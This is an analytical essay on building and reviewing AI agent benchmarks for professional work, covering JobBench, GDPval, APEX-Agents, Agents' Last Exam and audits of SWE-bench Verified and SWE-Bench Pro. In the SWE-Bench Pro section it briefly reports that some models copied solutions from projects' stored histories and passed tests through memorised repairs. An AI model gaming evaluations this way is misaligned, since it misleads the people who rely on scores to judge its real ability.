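*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with what workers want, which is not part of either of those rules. It uses WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, from one to five, how much they wanted AI to take over duties in their own occupations. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above three, ranked them by total wages and selected 35. Within those, they kept duties that also scored above three and that they could turn into digital tasks with checkable results. The benchmark has 130 tasks.

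One of a reporter's duties is checking facts against books, files and public records. In the JobBench task, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, works out where pollution exceeded the limits and prepares material for a story. Li and colleagues contrast this with a GDPval task in which the agent edits an article using a packet of sources assembled by someone else. The contrast is fair but limited, because they picked only one GDPval task per occupation for the comparison.

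The strongest agent in the JobBench paper, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on those tasks and 83.0% on GDPval. The choice of duties may explain part of that gap, but the scoring also differs, because JobBench awards points for meeting groups of criteria while GDPval compares deliverables with a professional's.

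JobBench deliberately samples the duties that workers want to hand over, rather than the whole job. These tend to be the tedious ones, while people keep the duties they enjoy or feel responsible for, so an agent could do well on JobBench and be no use for the rest of the occupation. Li and colleagues advise against using the results to decide whether AI can replace workers. Their last quality check narrows the sample further. They ran several agents on each draft task and kept it only if the agents between them satisfied more than 90% of its rubrics. This removes impossible tasks, but probably also some legitimate work that no current agent can do.

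All three teams chose their occupations or subfields systematically, but none drew individual tasks at random from a record of what people did at work. Experts or annotators supplied the tasks, and they presumably favoured work they could document and share. All three benchmarks therefore fail to meet Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition for generalising, which is that tasks are drawn independently and at random from one population.

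### Pricing tasks by hours and wages

By default, a benchmark counts all its tasks equally. The main alternative is to weight each task by its labour cost, which is the hours it takes a person multiplied by an hourly wage. For example, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) prices a customer-service task from τ-bench at $2.06, based on about six minutes of work at $20.59 an hour.

Patwardhan and colleagues priced GDPval's tasks in this way, using experts' estimates of the time and the median wage for the occupation. The public tasks average $398.46. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *$OneMillion-Bench*, built a whole benchmark around prices, with 400 tasks in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science. According to Li and colleagues, each price is the hours a senior expert would need multiplied by the market wage, and the score is the share of this priced work that an agent can reliably deliver.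 If pᵢ is the price of task i, and xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a score weighted by price is

score = Σ pᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

A score that weights tasks by price can depend heavily on a few long tasks. The median price in the full GDPval set is $147.31, but one task is priced at $32,028.70, about 6% of the total for all 1,320 tasks. An agent that failed only that task would score 99.9% if tasks were weighted equally and 93.8% if they were weighted by price. GDPval's headline result weights tasks equally, so prices do not affect it.

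Prices also depend on estimates of how long the tasks take, which can be wrong. When other experts carried out 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. Prices based on those estimates would have been about a quarter too high.

Even an accurate price measures the cost of labour, which can be very different from the value of the result. A lawyer may need only ten minutes to spot a clause that would have cost the client millions. Weighting tasks by price is reasonable for estimating how much paid labour agents could take over, but it is a poor guide to which tasks an employer most needs done correctly.

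### How weights can change the winner

Weights can decide which agent comes first. The January 2026 results for APEX-Agents give separate Pass@1 scores for each profession.

| | Banking | Consulting | Law | Equal weights | 30/60/10 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% | 23.0% | 23.7% |

The published ranking weights the three professions equally, because the benchmark has 160 tasks for each. A firm's work might instead be, for illustration, 30% banking, 60% consulting and 10% law. With those weights, Gemini 3 Flash would score 0.3 × 26.7 + 0.6 × 19.3 + 0.1 × 25.9 = 22.2 and GPT-5.2 would score 0.3 × 27.3 + 0.6 × 22.7 + 0.1 × 18.9 = 23.7, which reverses their published order.

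Whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash ranks higher depends on how much weight law gets. GPT-5.2 leads by 0.6 points in banking and 3.4 in consulting, but trails by 7.0 in law. If banking and consulting split the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.2 comes out ahead whenever law counts for less than about 22%. Weighting all three fields equally puts law at 33%, so Gemini 3 Flash comes first. The overall gap between the two was not statistically significant, so a buyer should not rely much on either ranking.

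The same thing happened in a related benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025). GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro overall, 67.0% to 64.3%, because it scored higher in law and medicine. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead in banking and consulting, so a firm that did only those two would rank it first. No set of weights is right for everyone. An economist might weight professions by wages or employment, and a firm should weight them by its own work, which it can do only if the scores for each profession are public.

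### When a narrow benchmark is enough

Much of this criticism is arguably misplaced. SWE-bench covers three of 23 job families because it tests software repair, and a company that wants its software repaired doesn't need a benchmark that also covers nursing or law. Broader coverage can even make a benchmark less useful. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation, far too few for an accounting firm to judge how well an agent does accounting.

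A rule from Hua and colleagues supports the objection. When the scoring does not check part of a deliverable, they ask whether the task materials or the benchmark's own claim call for that part. If so, the benchmark has a gap, and its authors should add a check or claim less. If not, that part is outside the benchmark's scope, and the score remains valid for the original claim. In a GDPval task on managing grants, for example, sign-off and archiving belong to the wider process and not to the task.

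The same reasoning applies to parts of a job. SWE-bench leaves out code review and deployment. This doesn't matter when testing whether agents can repair reported bugs, but it does when someone cites the score as evidence that an agent can replace a software engineer. The low coverage that Wang and colleagues found is therefore mainly a problem for people who use existing benchmarks to draw conclusions about the labour market.

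A benchmark that claims to test only one kind of work still needs a fair sample of that work. If a benchmark of contract review contained only confidentiality agreements, its authors would have to add other contracts or call it a test of reviewing confidentiality agreements, even if they had never claimed to test other legal work such as litigation.

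## Who writes the tasks

Sun and colleagues include a table that sorts 12 benchmarks, including their own, by where the tasks came from. Three teams took tasks from existing records, five relied on what the table calls curators, usually the research team and its helpers, and four used subject experts. The table has no category for tasks that a model drafts and a person edits, although that is probably the cheapest method.

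### Four ways to make a task

The tasks in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults. A script pairs each reported fault with the change that repaired it and the tests that came with the repair. Nobody has to invent the tasks, and collecting thousands of them costs little. But a fault report may omit a detail that the tests check, because it wasn't written as an exam question. The repair is also public, so a model may have seen it in training. OpenAI has audited tasks of this sort and now calls for coding tasks written specifically for benchmarks. Most professions have no comparable public records, and law firms, for example, do not publish their drafts.

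Researchers who write their own tasks know how scoring works and can control what each task tests, but they tend to write tasks about computers. Sun and colleagues mapped 55 subfields. Four benchmarks written by their curators (OSWorld, WebArena, Terminal-Bench 2 and PinchBench) each cover three to six of them, while GDPval covers 16. The map favours Agents' Last Exam, but there is no obvious reason why it would favour GDPval over the other four.

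Practitioners can bring real files and a sense of what a client would accept, but they are expensive. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for attorneys to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a legal task that takes ten hours to write costs $4,000 before review. Practitioners also seldom know how to make a result checkable. The engineers behind Agents' Last Exam try out experts' tasks and send back any that have gaps.

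A model can draft hundreds of tasks in an afternoon, including tasks too new to be in any training data. But the person editing them has to notice what is missing or false in drafts that read well, which may be harder than describing a job they remember.

### The case for expert authors

The argument for paying practitioners is that only they know what the work requires, what counts as an acceptable result, and which mistakes matter.

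Each task in the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of five linked assignments. In one task, a chip team still uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design, and the public project has since fixed several faults. The agent must work out which fixes affect the team's chips. One fix needs a signal that the old version does not have, so the agent has to adapt the fix rather than copy it. A task writer who had never maintained a chip would probably not know that fixes can need adapting in this way.

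Researchers can also know what a job involves. In software they are often practitioners themselves, and in other fields they can learn a good deal by asking. Practitioners, meanwhile, can know a job so well that they forget to write down what a stranger would need. GDPval therefore required a second person from the occupation to confirm that a colleague could complete each task with the context provided. Experts also know only the jobs they have done. *Continual Learning Exam* covers 89 professional roles with "50+" experts, so unless the true number is much higher, some experts wrote about more than one role.

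The claim about acceptable results holds better for a profession than for any one member of it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that when two GDPval graders compared the same deliverable with a professional's, they agreed 71% of the time on average, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Chance agreement would be about 50%. One expert's idea of a good memo is therefore only partial evidence of the profession's standard. This matters most when one person writes the request, the reference solution and the rubric, because that person's habits then become requirements.

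The claim about mistakes has better support. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost in GDPval, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, the grade for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A lay reader could spot an insult to a customer, but probably not a wrong diagnosis. In *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*, an advert for designers and writers, Mercor sought people who could flag work that is technically competent but "would not ship" because of branding, accessibility or licensing.

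Benchmark scores often don't reflect what experts know about which mistakes matter most. The all-or-nothing scoring in APEX-Agents, for example, penalizes an omission equally whether it would have annoyed the client or ended the deal. The people who receive the work, such as editors or clients, may also know better than those who produce it which mistakes matter.

Outside software, practitioners are the best available authors, provided each field has several and someone else helps with the scoring. This claim rests mostly on plausibility, because GDPval, APEX-Agents, Agents' Last Exam and *Continual Learning Exam* do not report comparing tasks that practitioners and researchers wrote from the same brief. Expert authorship also doesn't guarantee that a task reflects professional work. Subject experts wrote GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but both consist of academic questions.

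### What the recruitment rules establish

GDPval has the most detailed published rules for choosing task writers. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set, and the experts had 14 years' experience on average.

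A background check can confirm that someone held the job they claim, and an interview makes it harder to send a stand-in. The quiz presumably showed that applicants had understood the project's instructions. The researchers judged from the tasks themselves whether a person could write a clear request with a correct solution, which none of these checks shows. They promoted those who consistently did this well to reviewer.

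The management requirement brings in authors who decide every day whether work is acceptable, but some of them have not built a spreadsheet themselves for years. GDPval needed 30 tasks for each occupation and had at least five qualified experts to write them, so in an occupation with only five, each would have written six on average. If one of those five had spent a whole career at one kind of bank, about a fifth of the occupation's tasks might reflect how that kind of bank works.

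For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues used 256 experts, including former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers, with a mean of 12.9 years' experience and a median of 11. The paper gives much less detail about how they were vetted, other than that they came from Mercor's marketplace. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, candidates there take a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which they can retake up to three times, and a pass carries over to other suitable projects. Allowing retakes is fair to nervous candidates but also gives weak ones practice. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on Mercor's contractors, describes a recruit who also had to accept a background check and monitoring software. Both accounts concern Mercor in general, so they do not establish what checks the APEX-Agents experts went through.

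Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce for these jobs that includes professionals facing layoffs, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A lawyer who has just lost a job may know as much as an employed one, but the recent graduates would not meet GDPval's four-year rule. Some benchmark work requires much less. One advert on the job board PitchMeAI, for people to write prompts and rubrics, required only a bachelor's degree "completed or in progress". The job concerned general consumer questions, for which a student may be qualified.

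### Practitioners and academics in Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues describe their contributors as "250+ industry experts" and elsewhere as more than 300 practitioners. Their appendix lists 332 people who supplied data, with their affiliations. About three-quarters are at universities or research institutes. Roughly 40 are at companies, funds or foundations, including five at Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs or PIMCO. Another 40 are independent, and two are at high schools. Sun and colleagues describe the advisory committee as industry professionals and expert practitioners, but 13 of its 15 members are academics.

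An academic can also be a practitioner. The benchmark covers protein design and robotics, which people in university laboratories do for a living, and medical schools employ doctors. Some of the independent contributors may be working freelancers. In finance, law or manufacturing, a university affiliation is weaker evidence that a contributor is a practitioner. The list also does not connect names to tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether a banker or a finance lecturer wrote a given valuation task.

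Benchmark authors could fix this by stating the writer's occupation and years of experience beside each task. An entry such as "corporate lawyer, 12 years" would not identify anyone. Privacy does limit how much they can add. Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, removed anything from their public tasks that might identify the expert who wrote them.

### False credentials and AI-written tasks

There is little public evidence on whether task authors have lied about their credentials. The nearest evidence concerns hiring in general. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how the newsroom encountered AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam after advertising a single remote job. Benchmark projects also recruit remotely, so they probably attract some similar applicants. GDPval's acceptance rate of under 10% does not separate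 dishonest applicants from unsuitable ones, so teams could also report how many applicants failed the background check.

The evidence that contractors use AI for such work is stronger, but it concerns training data rather than benchmarks. Several people hired to review ChatGPT prompts and help train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026). The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their work for AI use.

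Mercor's *llm usage*, a page of rules for its experts, forbids them from using a model to assess other models' responses, write the experts' justifications or predict what code will do. Mercor also asks experts not to have a model rewrite their answers entirely, and says it flags submissions that are evidently AI-made. Flagging will catch careless people, but a lawyer who edits a model's draft with some care would probably go undetected.

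When a model drafts a task and an expert reviews it, the task may be as good as any other if the expert catches every error. But errors the expert misses can favor agents built on the same model. Suppose the model drafts the reference solution to a tax task and misses a deadline, and the expert overlooks the mistake. An agent built on that model is likely to miss the deadline too and match the reference, while a better agent that accounts for the deadline may fail.

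Benchmarks vary a good deal in the AI help they give task writers. OpenAI's models flagged possible errors in GDPval submissions, but experts decided what to change. The submission site for Agents' Last Exam has AI tools that help experts refine their proposals until every part is specified. *Continual Learning Exam* requires authentic input files rather than AI-generated ones, and a review agent checks for this.

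Labels can hide differences in how tasks were written. The CLE Team's comparison of benchmarks gives a benchmark a full tick if people wrote or individually verified every task, so a benchmark of tasks that lawyers wrote from real cases gets the same tick as one whose tasks a model wrote and lawyers approved. Five of the 23 other benchmarks in the table, including SWE-bench, get only a partial mark.

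### Writing tasks against particular models

Task writers for APEX-Agents could test their drafts on three models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Keeping the drafts that a model fails will lower that model's score, even if the tasks are otherwise ordinary.

Suppose a model passes half of the candidate tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its pass rate on the whole pool is 60%. The author runs the model once on each task and keeps only the tasks it fails. From 100 easier tasks and 100 harder ones, about 10 easier and 70 harder tasks remain. On a new attempt at these, the model's expected pass rate is

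(10 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.3) ÷ 80 = 37.5%

The model is exactly as capable as before, but its score has fallen by 22.5 points. In general, if p̄ is the average pass rate on the pool and Var(p) is the variance of the pass rate between tasks, then

expected score on the kept tasks = p̄ − Var(p) ÷ (1 − p̄)

In the example, this is 0.6 − 0.09 ÷ 0.4 = 0.375. If all the tasks were equally hard for the model, the variance would be zero and the selection would not change its score.

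The effect on a ranking depends on the other models. Another model that tends to fail the same tasks would also drop to 37.5%. The order would stay the same, but both models would look weaker than they are. A model that passes every task 60% of the time would still score 60% on the kept tasks, so it would look far better than the first model even though the two scored the same on the full pool. Real models probably fall between these cases.

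The APEX-Agents results fit this pattern. The three models available to the task authors scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not available to them, scored 23.0% and 24.0%. But there are other explanations. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, also outside the group, scored only 15.2%. The paper does not report how often authors rewrote a task because a model had passed it, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect from the published scores.

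Selecting tasks because models fail them also increases the share of broken tasks, whose wording, reference solution or tests make the score wrong. Suppose 5% of drafts are broken so that no agent can pass them, and a model passes 60% of the sound ones. About 12% of the drafts it fails are broken. If a stronger model passes 95% of the sound drafts, about half of the drafts it fails are broken.

Tasks that models fail become harder to write as models improve, because genuine failures become rarer. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that one expert who helped train OpenAI's o3 could write three or four linguistics tasks a week that the model failed, but found this harder with GPT-5.

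### What authors can disclose

Benchmark authors have good reason to look for hard tasks. If every agent scores 98%, the benchmark cannot show which one is better or whether next year's models have improved. A task distinguishes between two agents only if one is more likely to pass it than the other.

Tasks that are too hard also make it difficult to tell which agent is better. Sun and colleagues put 38 of their public tasks in a top tier called Last-Exam, where no system passed more than one task (2.6%). For now, that tier is almost as uninformative for comparing agents as a set of trivial tasks would be. Of the two other tiers, Near-Term contains work that current agents can partly do, and Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 subfields. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of Full-Spectrum and none of Last-Exam. The team built Full-Spectrum for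 coverage, so it is the best of the three for judging how agents do across the whole field.

Anyone who selects tasks by difficulty could at least report which models they used, whether they kept only tasks that a model failed, and how many drafts they discarded or rewrote. Vidgen and colleagues named their three models, so readers can compare those models' scores with the others. The same disclosure is useful when a team selects tasks that agents can mostly do. JobBench's team kept only tasks that several agents could almost complete between them, which probably raises scores.

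A team could also set aside a random sample of drafts before running any model on them, correct only the errors in those drafts, and report scores on that sample separately. The model in the example would score about 60% on the sample and 37.5% on the selected tasks. A bank could use the 60% to estimate how much of its ordinary work the agent can do. Researchers could use the harder, selected tasks to compare models, preferably ones that the authors did not use to write those tasks.

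## What expert review catches and what it misses

A draft task can look sound to everyone who reads it and still be broken. Suppose the Kenvue project folder held two valuation spreadsheets with different share prices. A banker who reviewed the task with the author's spreadsheet open would check the division, agree with 32.38 and approve the task. An equally expert banker who had only the request and the folder would have to choose a spreadsheet, and might open the other one, get a different ratio and discover the problem.

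### Five kinds of review

Benchmark teams use five main kinds of review, often in combination.

| Review | What happens | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by a peer | Someone from the occupation reads the request, materials, reference solution and scoring | Unrealistic requests, professional errors, missing criteria | Gaps that a reader fills in without noticing |
| Independent solving | An expert who did not write or review the task does it from scratch | Missing or conflicting materials, scoring that rejects correct work, wrong time estimates | Scoring that also accepts bad work |
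| Engineer's trial run | An engineer sets up the software and runs the task and its scoring | Missing files, crashes, tests that depend on the computer's setup | Professional errors |
| Committee decision | Several experts approve the task or send it back | Disputed standards, such as how close a figure must be | Problems that nobody has brought to the committee |
| Screening by a model | A model checks every draft for known problems | Omissions and mismatches across thousands of items | Unfamiliar problems, and errors the model would make itself |

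Scoring that is too lenient is especially hard to find. In APEX-Agents, experts graded each reference solution against its own rubric. This catches rubrics that contradict their reference solutions, but it can't show whether a rubric would reject a different correct answer or accept a wrong one. An independent solver can expose a rubric that rejects correct answers by submitting good work that fails. Someone has to submit bad work on purpose to expose a rubric that accepts wrong answers, as Zhu and colleagues did with an agent that returned empty responses.

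### Repeated reading in GDPval

GDPval checks its tasks mostly by having people read them. After an automatic screening, a generalist checks that the task follows the project's rules, and someone from the occupation judges whether it is representative and feasible. Another expert then works with the task's author to revise it until it is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each of the 1,320 tasks received at least three human reviews, and five on average. The researchers also regularly checked tasks that reviewers had approved.

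Reviewing a task again after each revision can catch mistakes that a correction introduced. But five successive reviews are not independent. Most reviewers came from the pool of task writers, and lead reviewers helped choose and mentor new ones, so they had similar training and would tend to overlook the same things. A later reviewer also presumably knew that others had already approved the task.

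Review missed some problems. The experts who later graded deliverables rated about 8% of the tasks underspecified, probably because using each request to choose between competing deliverables exposed gaps that a reader could miss. A vague request matters less in GDPval than in most benchmarks, because a human grader can accept any sensible reading of it. A fixed test that allowed only one reading could make the same task impossible.

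### Trial runs and committees

Agents' Last Exam also has engineers run the tasks. Sun and colleagues describe five stages:

1. The team recruits experts.
2. The experts submit past projects through a website.
3. Reviewers give each submission a verdict like those at an academic conference, from major revision to strong accept.
4. Engineers build the task, write its scoring script and try it out, and the system emails the expert if something is missing.
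5. An expert committee makes a final check.

A trial run is the surest way to find technical faults, including some that someone who only reads the task would be unlikely to notice. In the original SWE-bench, for example, some tests could fail just because the tester used Windows instead of Linux or a different version of Python, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

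The committee checks whether the reference solution is right, whether the agent has enough context, and whether the scoring limits are too strict or too lenient. In the injection-moulding task, it would have to decide whether 1% is the right tolerance, which requires knowing how much such simulations vary. If this is the same 15-member committee that advises the project, its members can hardly have such detailed knowledge of all 55 subfields.

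The team has released 150 of the 1,490 tasks and kept 1,017 private. The other 323 (22%) were still waiting for quality control. This backlog doesn't affect the published scores, which come from the public tasks. The totals don't include how many proposals reviewers rejected or sent back at each stage, which would be a better guide to how strict each stage is.

Some tasks share a scoring script. For example, one script scores 18 machining tasks that differ only in the workpiece and its reference. Reviewers who check that script carefully have checked the scoring for all 18, but a mistake they miss could make the scores wrong on every one of these tasks.

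*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 138 tasks mostly about software, had a separate panel of four experts review every task and sent back for revision any task they disagreed on. This rule lets one observant reviewer stop a bad task, but it also delays good ones. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, 34% of them would go back (1 − 0.9⁴). Revision would usually make the requests clearer, sometimes clearer than a real client's.

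### Reviewing criteria by the thousand

Rubrics also need review, and in a large benchmark they contain thousands of criteria. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used models to simulate 23 organisations and turned the work that arose in them into 406 benchmark tasks. A model drafted the rubrics, and a separate model review checked them for professional errors, gaps, overlaps and unjustified restrictions. Seventy-one experts also reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria and proposed 3,842 changes to the criteria (edits, removals, merges and splits).

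That is about 12 proposals for every 100 criteria, in rubrics that models had both written and reviewed. Not every proposal means a criterion was wrong, since merging two overlapping criteria is mostly tidying. But the figure also excludes missing requirements, which the experts could record separately.

An expert can see some gaps in a rubric by reading it. In one of the final tasks, an agent must explain three differences in a company's books that total $1,117.50. A rubric that checked only the total would pass an agent that invented an explanation for each difference. An accountant would probably notice this gap at once. The final rubric also assesses the basis for each explanation.

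Reviewers were familiar or very familiar with the task in 98.9% of 1,011 recorded assessments. But they had a lot to read, an average of about 15 tasks and 455 criteria each if one expert reviewed each candidate.

A bigger weakness is that Wei and colleagues kept changing the benchmark after the experts had reviewed it. Candidate tasks had about 31 criteria on average, and the released tasks have 12. The team used pilot results from several models to select tasks and criteria, then adapted them further without another round of human review. They can link expert feedback to 394 of the 406 final tasks, but for most tasks the experts reviewed an earlier version. The other 12 tasks have only a model's review. An expert who approved 31 criteria has not necessarily approved the 12 criteria that remain, because removing even one criterion can make a rubric too lenient.

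### Doing the tasks from scratch

For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had experts do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, giving them only tasks they had not written or reviewed. They found a minor problem with the request, rubric or metadata in 10% of the tasks. Other experts had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds, so this is evidence of what such review can miss.

The sample is small, and 10% of it is only about ten tasks. If the 96 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks with minor problems in the whole benchmark would run from about 6% to 18%. Vidgen and colleagues corrected the problems and applied the same corrections to the rest of the dataset. This fixes recurring mistakes, such as an unclear instruction about rounding, but not one-off mistakes, such as a wrong date in one file. At the same 10% rate, about 38 of the 384 tasks outside the sample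 would also have had a minor problem, and the team could correct only the problems that resembled those it had found.

The paper's account of the study does not include how often the experts' own answers passed the rubric, which would help readers interpret an agent's score. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 84.2%, is about as reliable as experienced professionals if they would pass 85% of the current tasks, but less reliable if they would pass nearly all of them.

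In the same study, experts overestimated how long tasks take. The paper reports an error of 33%, but this compares the estimate for the whole benchmark (1.82 hours) with the true time for the sample (1.37 hours). The estimate for the sample was 1.70 hours, which is about 24% too high.

Cost is the main reason teams don't have an outside expert solve every task. Solving all 1,320 GDPval tasks once more would cost about $517,000 in wages, at the prices Patwardhan and colleagues put on them. Solving a random sample is much cheaper and still gives a rough estimate of how many defects remain.

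### Three engineers for every SWE-bench problem

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of expert review falling short. Its tasks come from the original SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs without seeing the tests that check their repairs. OpenAI found that some of those tests rejected correct repairs and that many bug reports were too vague. It had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called these 500 human-validated, and AI companies then routinely reported scores on them when they released models.

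By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed problems, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any issue the engineers raised. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

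In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details a correct repair did not need. One of these problems comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmers who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name, although the user's report never mentions it. An engineer could fix the diagrams correctly and still fail the tests by choosing a different name.

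In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. For example, one code change to SymPy, a mathematics library, addressed three reports about a function that finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder on division. The SWE-bench problem describes only one of these reports, that the function missed zero as an answer. Models often corrected that fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

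OpenAI doesn't explain why the original reviewers missed these flaws, but both are easy to overlook when reading. In the pylint problem, the tests import get_annotation and the original repair defines it, so the two look consistent. A reviewer has to imagine a different repair to see the flaw. An engineer who wrote a repair without seeing the original and ran the tests would probably have gotten the import error immediately. A reader could find the SymPy flaw by comparing every test with the description, but doing that for 1,699 problems takes a lot of patience.

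### How much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a model kept failing them, and such problems are more likely to be broken. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least about 16.4% of the full set of 500 are flawed. Few of the other 362 can be impossible, because o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that accept a bad repair. An audit that starts from a model's failures is badly suited to finding such tests.

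In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. A second score would help because a model with the top score of 80.9% could have solved anywhere from about 77% of the 418 other problems, if it passed all 82 flawed ones, to about 97%, if it failed them all. Models can pass flawed problems, partly because they had memorised some of the original repairs.

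### The move to SWE-Bench Pro and back

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for its dashboard and describes the public set as 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI cited fewer and milder signs of memorised answers on SWE-Bench Pro, but that evidence doesn't show whether the tests were fair. Like SWE-bench Verified's tasks, SWE-Bench Pro's came from code changes and tests that programmers had written for their own projects.

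OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's new audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents explore the code, run tests and study failed attempts at the flagged tasks, after which a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

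The true share could be higher, because the filter may have missed broken tasks among the 445 it did not flag. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, and people who expect flaws tend to find them. OpenAI reduced this risk by having the engineers form a judgement before they read the automated analysis. It could also have mixed in some unflagged tasks, without identifying them, to see how often the engineers called those broken.

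The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Teams that use models to screen tasks may therefore miss many tests that accept incomplete work.

### How a model could score 80.3%

Before the audit, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The top model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so by their count it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones.

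This is partly because some tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass them. The engineers judged that about 69 tasks had such tests. Even a model that passed all 69 must also have passed at least 36 of the other 180 broken tasks.

It could have done so in several ways. A model familiar with a project's conventions might guess the details that the tests require, such as a function name. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' stored histories. The engineers may also have mislabeled some difficult or ambiguous tasks as broken.

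Because of the broken tasks, two very different models can have the same score. Suppose model A passes 90% of the sound tasks, 95% of those whose tests check too little, and 49% of the other broken ones. Using the engineers' counts, its score is

0.659 × 0.90 + 0.094 × 0.95 + 0.247 × 0.49 ≈ 80.3%

Model B passes only 75% of the sound tasks, but it has seen many of the original repairs, so it passes 89% of the other broken tasks and also scores about 80.3% overall. A company that wanted code repaired would much prefer model A, but it could not tell from the overall scores which model was better.

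### Why adding reviewers has limits

Adding reviewers reduces the number of missed defects, but only among defects that someone can see by reading the task. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of these, three together miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Suppose instead that a share h of defects can't be seen by reading, and that each of n reviewers has a chance c of catching any other defect. Then

share missed = h + (1 − h)(1 − c)ⁿ

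If a fifth of defects are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of catching any other defect, three reviewers miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4³, or about 25% of all defects. Ten reviewers would still miss just over 20%.

Having one of the three reviewers solve the task instead of reading it helps more. If that reviewer catches 60% of both visible and invisible defects, the share missed falls to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 13%. The 60% is an assumption, and the actual rate could be higher or lower.

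Even if every defect is visible, three reviewers may miss far more than 6.4%. For example, half the defects might be easy, with a 90% chance that any one reviewer catches each of them, and half hard, with a 30% chance. Each reviewer would still catch 60% on average, but three together would miss 17%, nearly all of them hard ones.

The calculation also assumes that one objection is enough to send a task back. If two of the three reviewers have to object, they catch only 65% of visible defects, hardly better than one reviewer alone. A benchmark paper that reports three reviewers per task should therefore explain what happened when they disagreed.

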